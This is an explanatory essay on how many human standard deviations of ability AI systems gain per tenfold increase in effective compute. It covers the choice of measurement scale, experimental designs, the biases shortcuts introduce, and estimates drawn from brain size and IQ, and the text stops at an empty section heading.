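# Do small increases in compute give large capability gains near human level?

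## The question and how the gain is measured

AI systems generally become more capable when their developers put more computation into them. Forecasters disagree about how much more capable, and the disagreement matters most near the level of human professionals. The answer affects estimates of how quickly AI could go from economically important to far beyond human ability, and of when that might happen. One example of the latter is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which derive the computation needed for transformative AI from quantities in biology.

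Suppose an AI system does some job about as well as the median person in the profession, and its developer can now afford ten times as much compute for a successor. The successor might be somewhat better, ahead of perhaps five in six people in the profession. Or it might be better than anyone alive, and people would have very little time to notice and react because a single round of spending covered the whole gap.

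### Compute, effective compute and slope

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The numbers are so large that researchers mostly count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

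A raw count of operations doesn't include improvements in algorithms. Effective compute does, because it multiplies physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the FLOP needed for a given performance counts the same as doubling physical compute. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains a model on $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 algorithms would have taken $10^{26}$ FLOP. So the algorithms have become about 3.3 times as efficient, physical compute has tripled, and effective compute has risen by one order of magnitude (OOM).

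The 3.3 figure partly reflects the larger training run, because many innovations help more in large runs than in small ones. In Davidson's example, the 2026 methods are worth only a factor of 2.5 on the 2025 budget. The measurements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also suggest that many gains people credit to a stream of new algorithms result from growing compute. Effective compute is still a useful common measure, but a quoted number of OOMs is somewhat imprecise, especially in scenarios where the hardware stays fixed and only the methods improve.

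Ability is often expressed in standard deviations (SDs), the usual measure of spread in a population. If ability follows a bell curve, someone 1 SD above the average is ahead of 84% of people, and someone 2 SDs above is ahead of 98%. On IQ tests, one SD is 15 points. The human range at a task is the span from a beginner or weak performer to the best human. The slope is the number of human SDs of ability that a system gains per tenfold increase in effective compute.

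With a slope of $s$, closing a gap of $g$ SDs takes $g/s$ OOMs of effective compute, or a factor of $10^{g/s}$. For example, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that an AI company's few best researchers are roughly 3 SDs above its median employee. Closing that gap takes 3 OOMs (1,000 times the compute) at a slope of 1, but 0.75 OOM (about 5.6 times) at a slope of 4. A developer might achieve the smaller increase in one generation of models.

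| Slope (SDs per OOM) | Rank of a median performer after a tenfold increase, in a profession of 2 million | Factor of effective compute to close a 3 SD gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 617,000th | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | about 317,000th | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 45,500th | 32 |
| 4 | about 63rd | 5.6 |
| 6 | ahead of everyone | 3.2 |

Serious estimates cover much of that table. Redwood Research settles on about 1.2 SDs per OOM, based mainly on language models' results on exams and contests, while its comparison with human brain sizes gives 2 to 6. The 1.2 figure covers only part of the gain, because it assumes that the same tenfold increase in compute also provides three times as many copies of the system, each running 1.25 times as fast.

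### What "easy" can mean

People who expect fast progress around the human level sometimes say that intelligence will turn out to be easy. This conflates three claims: ability may rise steeply with compute, a small rise in ability may have large effects on science, the economy or a contest between rivals, and the next tenfold increase in effective compute may be cheap or quick to obtain.

Each can be true without the others. A proofreading system might go from the median to beyond the best human with one more OOM of compute, but if the median proofreader already catches 98% of errors, customers will barely notice the improvement, despite the steep slope. AI research seems to be the opposite. Redwood Research observes that the best research scientist at an AI company makes much better use of its computers than the median one does, so even a gentle slope could matter a great deal there.

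Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes the view of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. Altman also describes the value of linearly increasing intelligence as "super-exponential". On this view, every tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by the same amount, which may be small, but each successive gain is worth more than the last.

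The time needed to close a capability gap also depends on how fast compute grows. If effective compute grows by $r$ OOMs a year, a gap of $g$ SDs takes $g/(s \times r)$ years to close. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that the efficiency of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, improves threefold a year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grows by a little over one OOM a year, which would close the 3 SD gap in under three years at a slope of 1. If the slope were 4 but a shortage of money or electricity limited growth to 0.1 OOM a year, the same gap would take longer to close, seven and a half years, despite the steeper slope.

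Supply also changes over time. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. Faster improvement could come from a higher $s$ or a higher $r$, but help from AI with the research would mostly raise $r$, so the finding is weak evidence about the slope.

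Cunningham and colleagues separate the claims formally in a model of AI systems that help to improve AI. The model uses elasticities, where the elasticity of one quantity to another is the percentage by which the first changes when the second rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency raises capability, capability raises research effort, and research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, and each of these effects has its own elasticity. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three, so one low elasticity can offset two high ones.

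### The choice of scale

Everything so far takes a scale of ability for granted, and a curve that is straight on one scale bends on another.

Test scores are easy to collect and humans can take the same tests, but the scores have a floor and a ceiling, which can distort the size of a gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was long a standard for language models, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, while random guessing would give 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%. From these scores alone, progress would seem to have jumped with GPT-4 and then nearly stopped.

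Scores also depend on how much compute evaluators let a system use while it works. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising this limit changes the measured ability of AI agents and how fast frontier systems appear to improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

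Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get past the floors and ceilings by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that model $m$ scores

$$\sigma(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b))$$

on benchmark $b$. Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. Set $\alpha_b$ to 1 and let a model improve by one unit. On a test that is far too hard for it, its score goes from 5% to 12%. On a well-matched test the score goes from 38% to 62%, and on an easy one from 95% to 98%. The improvement in capability is identical each time.

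On this scale, the best models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. The same progress is exponential when measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a human would need. Ho and colleagues found that their units track the logarithm of task length, so the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 correspond to tasks about 48 times as long. Neither description is more correct. The data do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the researchers had to define both using a single benchmark.

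The gain can also be measured by pretraining loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the company's recent models. Loss therefore fell by only about a fifth between models that could converse fluently and models with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores 137, less than o1 and o3.

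Notes from the Circus argues that "linearly increasing intelligence" means something only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, and that nobody has shown this. One could raise the same objection to measuring slopes on any scale. It seems right about intelligence in general, but it is weaker against task length or rank among chess players, which people can observe without deciding what intelligence is.

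Measuring the gain in research output, money or years also partly avoids the problem, because the result then doesn't depend on the capability scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the elasticity of capability to effective compute at about 6.5 under one particular definition of capability, and a different definition would give a different number. But stretching the scale raises that elasticity and lowers the next one, from capability to research effort, by the same factor, so their product doesn't change. This approach requires knowing the later links, and Cunningham and colleagues regard the link from capability to research effort as the hardest to measure.

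### Elo ratings, SDs and the edge of the human range

Elo ratings, which come from chess, convert a difference in rating into expected results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent over a series of games. Programs can play each other, so the scale extends past the best human. Most occupations have no such contests, but standard deviations (SDs) are available for nearly anything that people do with varying skill, so they can be used to compare a Go program with a language model or a brain.

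Standard deviations (SDs) work less well as a unit at the top of the human range. In a profession of two million people, 5 SDs above the median is slightly better than the best member. Redwood Research extends the scale by imagining more Earths, so that 6 SDs is the best member across 500 Earths and 7 SDs is the best across 400,000. It guesses that human variation ends somewhere around 7 to 9 SDs. Past that, an SD is a distance along an extrapolated bell curve and doesn't correspond to the ability of any possible person.

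Gains can also be measured by rank instead of SDs, and the two measures give very different results beyond the human range. Going from the 1,000th best engineer to the 100th is a tenfold improvement in rank, and Redwood Research suggests a twentyfold improvement per OOM as an alternative to its 1.2 SDs. Within the human range the two rules roughly agree. Going from the edge of the top quarter of a two-million-person profession to its best member takes 3.6 OOMs by SDs and 4.4 by rank. But if an AI starts slightly below the best human researchers and gains 6 OOMs, the rank rule makes it comparable to the best researcher from about a million Earths, while the SD rule puts it 11 SDs above the median, which on a normal curve is the best of more than $10^{21}$ Earths. Redwood Research prefers SDs overall but suspects that rank predicts better right around the top humans. A slope in SDs is therefore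 most informative inside the human range and perhaps a short way beyond it.

Giving a system a single position in the range is also a simplification, because a system that matches top experts across a whole profession may be far better than them at some parts of the work.

### How the question arose

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much cognitive improvement results when a mind uses computing power and thought to build better minds. Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on $k$, the average number of neutrons that each neutron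 goes on to produce. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1, grows steadily if $k$ is slightly above 1, and explodes if $k$ is well above 1.

Yudkowsky set out arguments for both a fizzle and an explosion. The argument for a fizzle is that most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for a linear gain in performance. On that assumption, an AI that invests an amount of work $w$ in itself gets back $\log(w)$, and reinvesting the proceeds yields $\log(w + \log(w))$. For $w = 1{,}000$, the return goes from 6.908 to 6.915 and then barely rises. The argument for an explosion is that large cognitive gains in human ancestry did not need exponentially more evolution. The single number $k$ is convenient, but it combines the slope, the effects of ability and the work needed for the next improvement, so two people can agree on $k$ for quite different reasons.

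AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, narrowed the question to hardware in *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017). It asked how much better roughly the same algorithms perform when run on more hardware. The answer matters, it said, because if performance grows faster than hardware, then once a human-level system costs as much as a human, doubling the hardware would more than double the performance, and superhuman value for money would be available immediately. The page did not answer the question, but it showed that the apparent size of the gain depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points, a slope of about 4.4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in hardware. Measured in IQ, the gains are only logarithmic. But if 20 points above the smartest human is enough to open up fields where thousands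 of scientists have failed, the gains in discovery are enormous.

Someone later asked on an internet forum why so many people expect intelligence to be "easy", meaning that returns to investment in cognition would stay steady or decline only slowly at and just beyond the human frontier. The questioner found this expectation baffling, partly because gains in predictive accuracy shrink. Repeatedly halving the remaining error takes a predictor from 50% accuracy to 75%, then 87.5%, then 93.75%, with each gain half the size of the last. Someone replied by pointing to long chains of reasoning instead. With 99% accuracy per step, a chain of about 10 steps has a 90% chance of being right, and raising per-step accuracy to 99.9% allows about 105 steps with the same chance.

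## What would count as evidence

Arguments about error rates and chains of reasoning can make either answer sound plausible. Measurements are more useful, because a gain of 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude of compute would look very different from a gain of 4.

### What each slope predicts

The table compares the two slopes, with the human range defined as 2 SDs below the median to 5 SDs above it. The top of that range is roughly the level of the best person in a profession of two million.

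| Observation | Slope of 1 | Slope of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of a model with three times the compute of a sibling at the human median | ahead of 68% of people | ahead of 97% of people |
| Growth in effective compute while a system crosses the human range | 10,000,000-fold | 56-fold |
| Advantage of a brain with 10% more effective compute | 0.6 IQ points | 2.5 IQ points |
| Lead of a developer with 16 times a rival's effective compute | 1.2 SDs | 4.8 SDs |

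The most direct test compares models from one family, trained with the same methods at several compute levels. If the runs are one OOM apart, about seven models will land inside the human range at a slope of 1, but only one or two will at a slope of 4. Measuring a steep slope therefore requires closely spaced runs. If one model is below the range and the next, one OOM up, is above it, the experimenter learns only that the slope is at least 7.

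The compute used to cross the human range gives the same information over a longer stretch. If effective compute grows by a little over one order of magnitude a year, the crossing would take more than six years at a slope of 1 and about a year and a half at a slope of 4. But methods change a lot in six years, so the compute count has to include algorithmic progress.

Comparing human brains can test the slope only if we know how to count their compute. Two people who are 2 SDs apart should differ 100-fold in effective compute if the slope is 1, and about threefold if it is 4. Brain size varies far less than 100-fold, which seems to favour the steep slope. But genes or education might let one person get more out of the same number of neurons, and that would also count as higher effective compute. A sharper prediction is that, with everything else equal, a somewhat larger brain should bring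 a gain that shows up in a big sample if the slope is steep, and almost none if it is shallow.

The number of months between leading and trailing developers is weak evidence about the slope. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the top US labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. The think tank IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, while the research group Epoch AI finds an actual lag of about seven. A factor of 16 is 1.2 OOMs, and at a little over one OOM a year a rival needs about 13 months to make that up, whether each OOM brings 1 SD or 4. Measuring the slope requires giving both developers' models the same tests and expressing the gap in SDs.

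Physical compute is also a poor guide to effective compute here, because it doesn't include differences in efficiency. In the data behind *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), training compute differs by a factor of 1,321 between the 5th and 95th percentiles of models. Efficiency also varies a lot, even among models from the same developer and after adjusting for publication date. Models at the 90th percentile turn compute into benchmark performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, a difference of 1.6 orders of magnitude.

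### The clean experiment

Ideally, one developer would fix a training recipe, including the architecture, data and reinforcement learning stage, and use it to train separate models at perhaps seven compute budgets, spaced half an order of magnitude apart. Each run would be compute-optimal, meaning that no other split of the budget between model size and training data would give a better result. Because the recipe is fixed, physical and effective compute would rise together, and nobody would have to estimate how much the algorithms had improved.

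The experimenters would then write new tasks, keep them unpublished, and give them to the models and to humans under the same conditions. They would convert each model's score into a position among the humans and plot it against the logarithm of compute. The slope of the line would measure how much a model's position changes for a given proportional increase in compute, and several runs would also show whether the line bends.

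The human half of the experiment may be harder. Only about one person in 740 is more than 3 SDs above the median, so a random sample of 200 professionals will probably include none of them. The experimenters would have to recruit top performers and use another source to establish how rare they are. They would also need weak performers, because a baseline of experts alone fixes one point on the scale but doesn't show how large an SD is.

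### How shortcuts bias the slope

Real studies take shortcuts, and most of these push the measured slope in a direction that one can work out in advance.

Researchers can save compute by testing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training, instead of training several models. But developers usually improve performance by reducing the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, as a run goes on, and an early checkpoint hasn't had this benefit. It is also too large for the compute used so far, so a separate run with a smaller model and the same compute would have done better. Weak early checkpoints exaggerate the later gain, which makes the estimated slope too high. Redwood Research raises this problem about its own estimate from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which used the training curve of a single run because it had no set of separate compute-optimal runs.

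Even separate runs can mislead if the smallest one went badly. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of reference models for comparing training data, warns that a steep trend between two outside models may partly reflect a weak small model. Two points aren't enough to detect this, which is another reason to want six or seven.

Counting only physical compute also inflates the slope, because it ignores algorithmic progress between models. Suppose the true slope is 1, and a developer triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Effective compute rises by 0.95 OOMs, so ability rises by 0.95 SDs. Dividing that gain by the 0.48 OOMs of added physical compute gives a slope of 2.

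Counting only pretraining makes the error worse, because reinforcement learning can raise ability while pretraining loss hardly changes. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss at OpenAI differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. An estimate based only on pretraining could therefore be badly wrong for a recent model, even though it was tolerable for GPT-4.

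Counting effective compute fixes this in principle but introduces some circularity. Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from performance, so they need to know how much compute alone would have improved performance. A lower estimate of compute's effect leads them to attribute more of the improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues found that the estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency ranged from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models they used to estimate the effect of compute.

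Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The student's compute budget leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and the effect on capability can be large. Hindustan Times describes a small model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Distillation can bias the slope in either direction, depending on which model is the student. If a developer distils the small members of a family from the big one, the small ones look too good for their compute and the slope comes out too low. The same happens when a trailing developer distils from the leader's model, and IFP estimates that distillation recovers about half of the 13 months. If the newer and larger of two models is the distilled one, the slope comes out too high.

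Test contamination, where the test questions were in a model's training data, mostly biases the slope upwards, because larger models memorise more and answers have had more time to leak into the training data of newer ones. But if every model has memorised the answers, they all score near the top and the slope seems to disappear. Using unpublished questions solves only part of the problem, because *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows that choosing training data that resembles a test raises scores on it. A developer who does more of this with each generation will seem to get more from compute than it does.

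Test ceilings and floors usually lower the measured slope. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), which compares language model designs at matched compute, scores on most tasks stay near chance at first, then rise quickly and level off. GPT-4 scored near the top of the scale on the verbal part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, and Redwood Research notes that this may understate its gain over GPT-3.5. At the low end, Ho and colleagues suspect they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

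Uneven skill profiles are probably the hardest problem to remove. Suppose half of a test is algebra and half is spatial puzzles. A family of models goes from failing to passing the algebra within one OOM of compute, and does the same with the puzzles starting two OOMs after the algebra did. The total score takes three OOMs to rise, although each skill needed only one. People who are good at algebra tend to be good at the puzzles too, so human scores don't show the same plateau in the middle. A total score can therefore make a steep slope look shallow, which is a reason to look at single questions.

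### The width of a question

Item response theory is the standard way of doing that in educational testing. It gives every question a curve showing the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that someone of ability $\theta$ succeeds is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly, so a harder question has its curve further to the right. The discrimination $a$ sets how steep the curve is, and a question with high discrimination separates people slightly below its difficulty from people slightly above it (*FoundationalASSIST*, 2026, a dataset of students' answers). Ho and colleagues use a formula with the same shape but apply it to a benchmark's average score.

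One can also describe a curve by its width, the distance in ability over which the chance of success rises from 10% to 90%. The width is $4.39/a$. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example of a steep question, with a discrimination of about 2.45 and so a width of about 1.8 units.

In 2026 a writer on an internet forum proposed using these widths to measure the slope. Take questions from an IQ test and find the width of each curve among humans, in SDs. Then give the same questions to a range of models and find the width in OOMs of effective compute. If a question's curve is $W_H$ SDs wide in humans and $W_M$ OOMs wide in models, then the slope is

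$$s = \frac{W_H}{W_M}$$

Suppose a person's chance of answering a question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs. If models need 3.3 OOMs of compute to make the same improvement, the slope is 1 SD per OOM. If they need 0.83 OOMs, the slope is 4 SDs per OOM.

This method avoids the problem of uneven skill profiles. If models find a question unusually hard, its curve sits further to the right, but its width can stay the same, so experimenters don't have to rate a model's overall ability. Contamination is a bigger obstacle, because models may have read the answers to the standard IQ questions for which human curves already exist. The experimenters would need unpublished questions and would have to test many people on them. Nobody appears to have done the whole experiment.

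It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the two widths reflect the same thing. People of equal general ability have had different schooling and know different facts, so one may get a question right where another fails. These differences flatten the human curve. Models from one recipe were all trained on the same text and probably differ less in this way, which would make their curves narrower and the estimated slope too high. Testing models from many developers would restore the differences in knowledge, but would also introduce differences in algorithms.

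*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that discrimination, the steepness of a question's curve, varies about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. A comparison of human and model curves therefore has to use the same questions for both and can't rely on a typical width. Human datasets tend to have thousands of test-takers, but studies of language models have many questions and few models, so their estimates of each width are noisy.

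The unit of width also matters, because it depends on the spread of ability among the models tested. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) gives a median discrimination of 1.49 for questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. That is a width of about 2.9 SDs. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes clear that such numbers describe questions relative to a particular population of models. If one SD in that population corresponded to half an OOM of compute, the width would be about 1.5 OOMs, and if it corresponded to two OOMs, the width would be nearly 6.

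A question may not have a single width. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translations of the same benchmark questions. Mostly the same questions are hard for models across languages, but discrimination, the steepness of a question's curve, is much less stable. If translation can change the steepness, switching from human to machine test-takers might too.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison is *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026). It tested whether 42 language models could recover the discrimination of reading comprehension questions, which was already known from students. In one version, the models predicted the discrimination. In the other, they answered the questions, and the researchers used the pattern of answers as a stand-in for students. The models struggled, which is mildly discouraging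 for the proposal, though the study didn't test widths against compute.

### Studies that come near

Researchers have done parts of the clean experiment well. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* perhaps has the best design on the compute side. It used 53 models for each dataset, more than 500 in all, with budgets from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The researchers predicted how well a model of a given size and amount of training would compress the text of each benchmark, then converted this into a predicted score. This let them compare datasets at any budget, with compute split optimally between model size and training. But the tests were public, there was no human range to compare with, and the largest budget was far below those of models with professional-level skills.

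*Open-sci-ref-0.02* has similar strengths. Its controlled runs share an architecture, training recipe, method of counting compute and evaluation procedure, and differ only in data and scale. Ho and colleagues used larger, existing models. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of training compute within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models per generation and distilled models excluded. Fitting within a generation holds the recipe roughly constant, but a line fitted to four points is uncertain, and the scores again come from public benchmarks.

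*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) combines item response theory with predictions from compute, which is close to the machine half of the forum proposal. It also uses the probability a model assigns to the right answer, which gives more information about where the model is on the curve than scoring its answer as right or wrong, as we would a person's.

*TasteVal* (2026) tests research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. It compares AI systems with human experts by how much compute their experiments need. A single reference point works only over a limited range, so *TasteVal* used three (GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0) and linked neighbouring ones through models that could be measured against both. The ratio between neighbouring references varied up to ninefold from task to task, which illustrates how uneven skills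 can be. Because the experts are treated as a single reference point, the design can't express a model's lead in human standard deviations.

Large developers train series of models near the human level, so they probably have the runs that would fill the gap between these studies. But Kaplan says that labs rarely share even their pretraining loss curves.

### How far a measurement should move an estimate

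Suppose that a study measures a slope of 1.2, and that only two values are possible, 1 and 4. If the measurement error follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the result favours the shallow slope by a factor of

$$\frac{P(1.2 \mid s=1)}{P(1.2 \mid s=4)} = \exp\left(\frac{(1.2-4)^2-(1.2-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{3.9}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the error is 1 SD per OOM, this result favours the shallow slope by about 49 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now be 98% confident in the shallow slope, and someone who began at 10 to 1 for the steep slope should now favour the shallow one by about 5 to 1. If the error is 3 SD per OOM, the same result favours the shallow slope by only about 1.5 to 1. The person who began with even odds should then be 61% confident in the shallow slope, and the person who favoured the steep slope should barely change their view.

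So the strength of the evidence depends heavily on $\sigma$, which has to cover every source of error, including bad guesses about effective compute. Estimating $\sigma$ only from the scatter of the points around a fitted line usually gives a much smaller value, which would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

A bias with a known direction matters even more. If the error is still 1 but ceilings and uneven skills have lowered the result by 1 SD per OOM, true slopes of 1 and 4 should produce readings of around 0 and 3. A reading of 1.2 then favours the shallow slope by only 2.5 to 1. If the study instead counted only physical compute, and this raised the result by 1, the expected readings are 2 and 5, and the same reading of 1.2 favours the shallow slope by about 1,000 to 1.

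Averaging nine independent measurements of 1.2, each with an error of 3, would give an error of 1. Averaging nine measurements on language models would reduce the error less, because they tend to share the same public tests and the same guesses about algorithmic progress. Brains and game-playing programs are less similar to the systems people want to forecast, but measurements on them have different sources of error.

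## Brain size and intelligence among humans

On average, people with bigger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. If a bigger brain also performs more computation, we can use the size of this advantage to estimate the slope without relying on benchmarks or guesses about algorithmic progress. These estimates are high, up to 8 SDs per OOM, but changing any one of several assumptions can halve them.

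### The calculation

Redwood Research takes one standard deviation (SD) of brain volume to be about 12%, and the correlation between volume and IQ to be about 0.3. A brain 1 SD larger than average therefore goes with an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher, or 4.5 points. A tenfold increase in volume takes about 20 successive increases of 12%, or 20 SDs, which corresponds to an IQ gain of 6 SDs. If training compute is proportional to brain volume, each tenfold increase in compute also corresponds to a gain of 6 SDs.

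Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts from the estimate that 10% more computing power in a brain adds about 5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 steps of 10%, which add up to 120 points, or 8 SDs. Davidson calls this "extrapolating heroically". If one SD of brain volume is 12%, the 5-point figure implies a correlation of about 0.4 between volume and IQ, and most studies find a lower one. But the SD may be smaller. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) reports a mean volume of 1,168 cm³ and an SD of 111 cm³, or 9.5%, in about 20,000 British adults. With that SD, the 5-point figure implies a correlation of only 0.32.

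The same formula covers all of these estimates. If $\rho$ is the correlation, $v$ is one SD of volume as a fraction of the average, and compute grows as the $k$-th power of volume, then the slope is

$$s = \frac{\rho \, \ln 10}{k \, \ln(1+v)}$$

The exponent $k$ is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody knows which quantity in an AI system corresponds to brain volume. Redwood Research's slope of 6 assumes $k = 1$. But developers who make a model ten times as large usually also train it on about ten times as much data, so its training compute rises a hundredfold. If a larger brain corresponds to a larger model trained on proportionally more data, $k$ is 2 and the slope falls to 3. Davidson considers the same adjustment, which spreads the 120 points over two OOMs, giving 4 SDs per OOM.

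This adjustment is probably too large. People with bigger brains don't get more years of experience, so they get their advantage on IQ tests without extra data. Setting $k$ to 2 counts the compute needed to learn from extra data but leaves out the ability that data would add. Davidson instead counts the computation a brain does over a lifetime of learning, which grows only tenfold in a tenfold larger brain and so keeps $k$ at 1.

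The number of synapses, the connections between neurons, might grow faster than brain volume, because each neuron in a bigger brain has more neighbours to connect to. If the growth is halfway between linear and quadratic, a 12% larger brain has about 19% more synapses. Redwood Research puts the slope in that case at 5, but its own method gives about 4. Quadratic growth gives 3. Redwood Research also notes that a tenfold larger brain uses ten times as much computation while it thinks, whereas a model with ten times the training compute needs only about three times as much computation to run. It therefore suggests that 4 to 5 SDs is the fairer reading of the human data for a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

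| Correlation | One SD of volume | Growth of compute with volume | Slope (SDs per OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.5% | proportional | 7.6 |
| 0.3 | 12% | proportional | 6.1 |
| 0.2 | 12% | proportional | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 12% | power of 1.5 (denser synapses) | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 12% | squared (more data, or much denser synapses) | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 12% | squared | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 12% | fourth power (more data and much denser synapses) | 1.0 |

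The estimate falls to 1, which is close to Redwood Research's estimate from language models, only if the correlation is low and the assumptions about both data and synapses are the least favourable ones.

### How strong the correlation is

*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) reports that the first brain-scan study of brain size and intelligence, with 40 college students, found a correlation of 0.51. Larger samples gave lower correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. It also repeated the analysis with many different choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. The most extreme choices gave 0.10 and 0.37, and three quarters of the reasonable ones gave 0.26 or less.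 If one SD of volume is 12% and compute is proportional to volume, a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a slope of 4.9, and the extremes correspond to slopes of 2.0 and 7.5.

Selective publication probably inflates these averages. In an earlier meta-analysis that Nave and colleagues cite, the correlation was 0.30 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones. Poor intelligence tests lower the averages, because noise in the scores weakens the correlation. Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, found correlations of 0.39 in studies with excellent tests, 0.32 in those with good tests and 0.21 in those with fair ones. The slope is meant to reflect ability rather than test scores, so some upward correction for noisy tests seems right.

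Nave and colleagues avoided selective publication by registering their analysis plan in advance. Using brain scans of 13,608 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence test scores after adjusting for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry. The test was crude, with 13 questions in two minutes, and people who took it twice often got different scores. Correcting for this raises the correlation to as much as 0.25. Cox and colleagues used a better measure, a general factor from four different tests, and found a correlation of 0.276. They also used UK Biobank volunteers, so the two results are not independent.

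Nave and colleagues also report the effect in physical units, so we can calculate a slope without estimating the SD of brain volume. People with an extra 100 cm³ of grey and white matter scored 0.17 SDs higher on the test, on average. At the average brain size that Cox and colleagues report, 100 cm³ is 8.6% of the brain, and 28 successive increases of 8.6% make a tenfold increase. The slope is then 4.8 SDs per OOM, or about 6 after correcting for noise in the test.

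In the uncorrected UK Biobank figure, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 3 more IQ points. If compute is proportional to brain volume, this is far more than the 0.6 points expected at a slope of 1 and slightly more than the 2.5 expected at a slope of 4. The slope could be 1 only if about four fifths of the association came from something other than size, or if the brain's compute grew with nearly the fifth power of its volume.

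### Whether size is the cause

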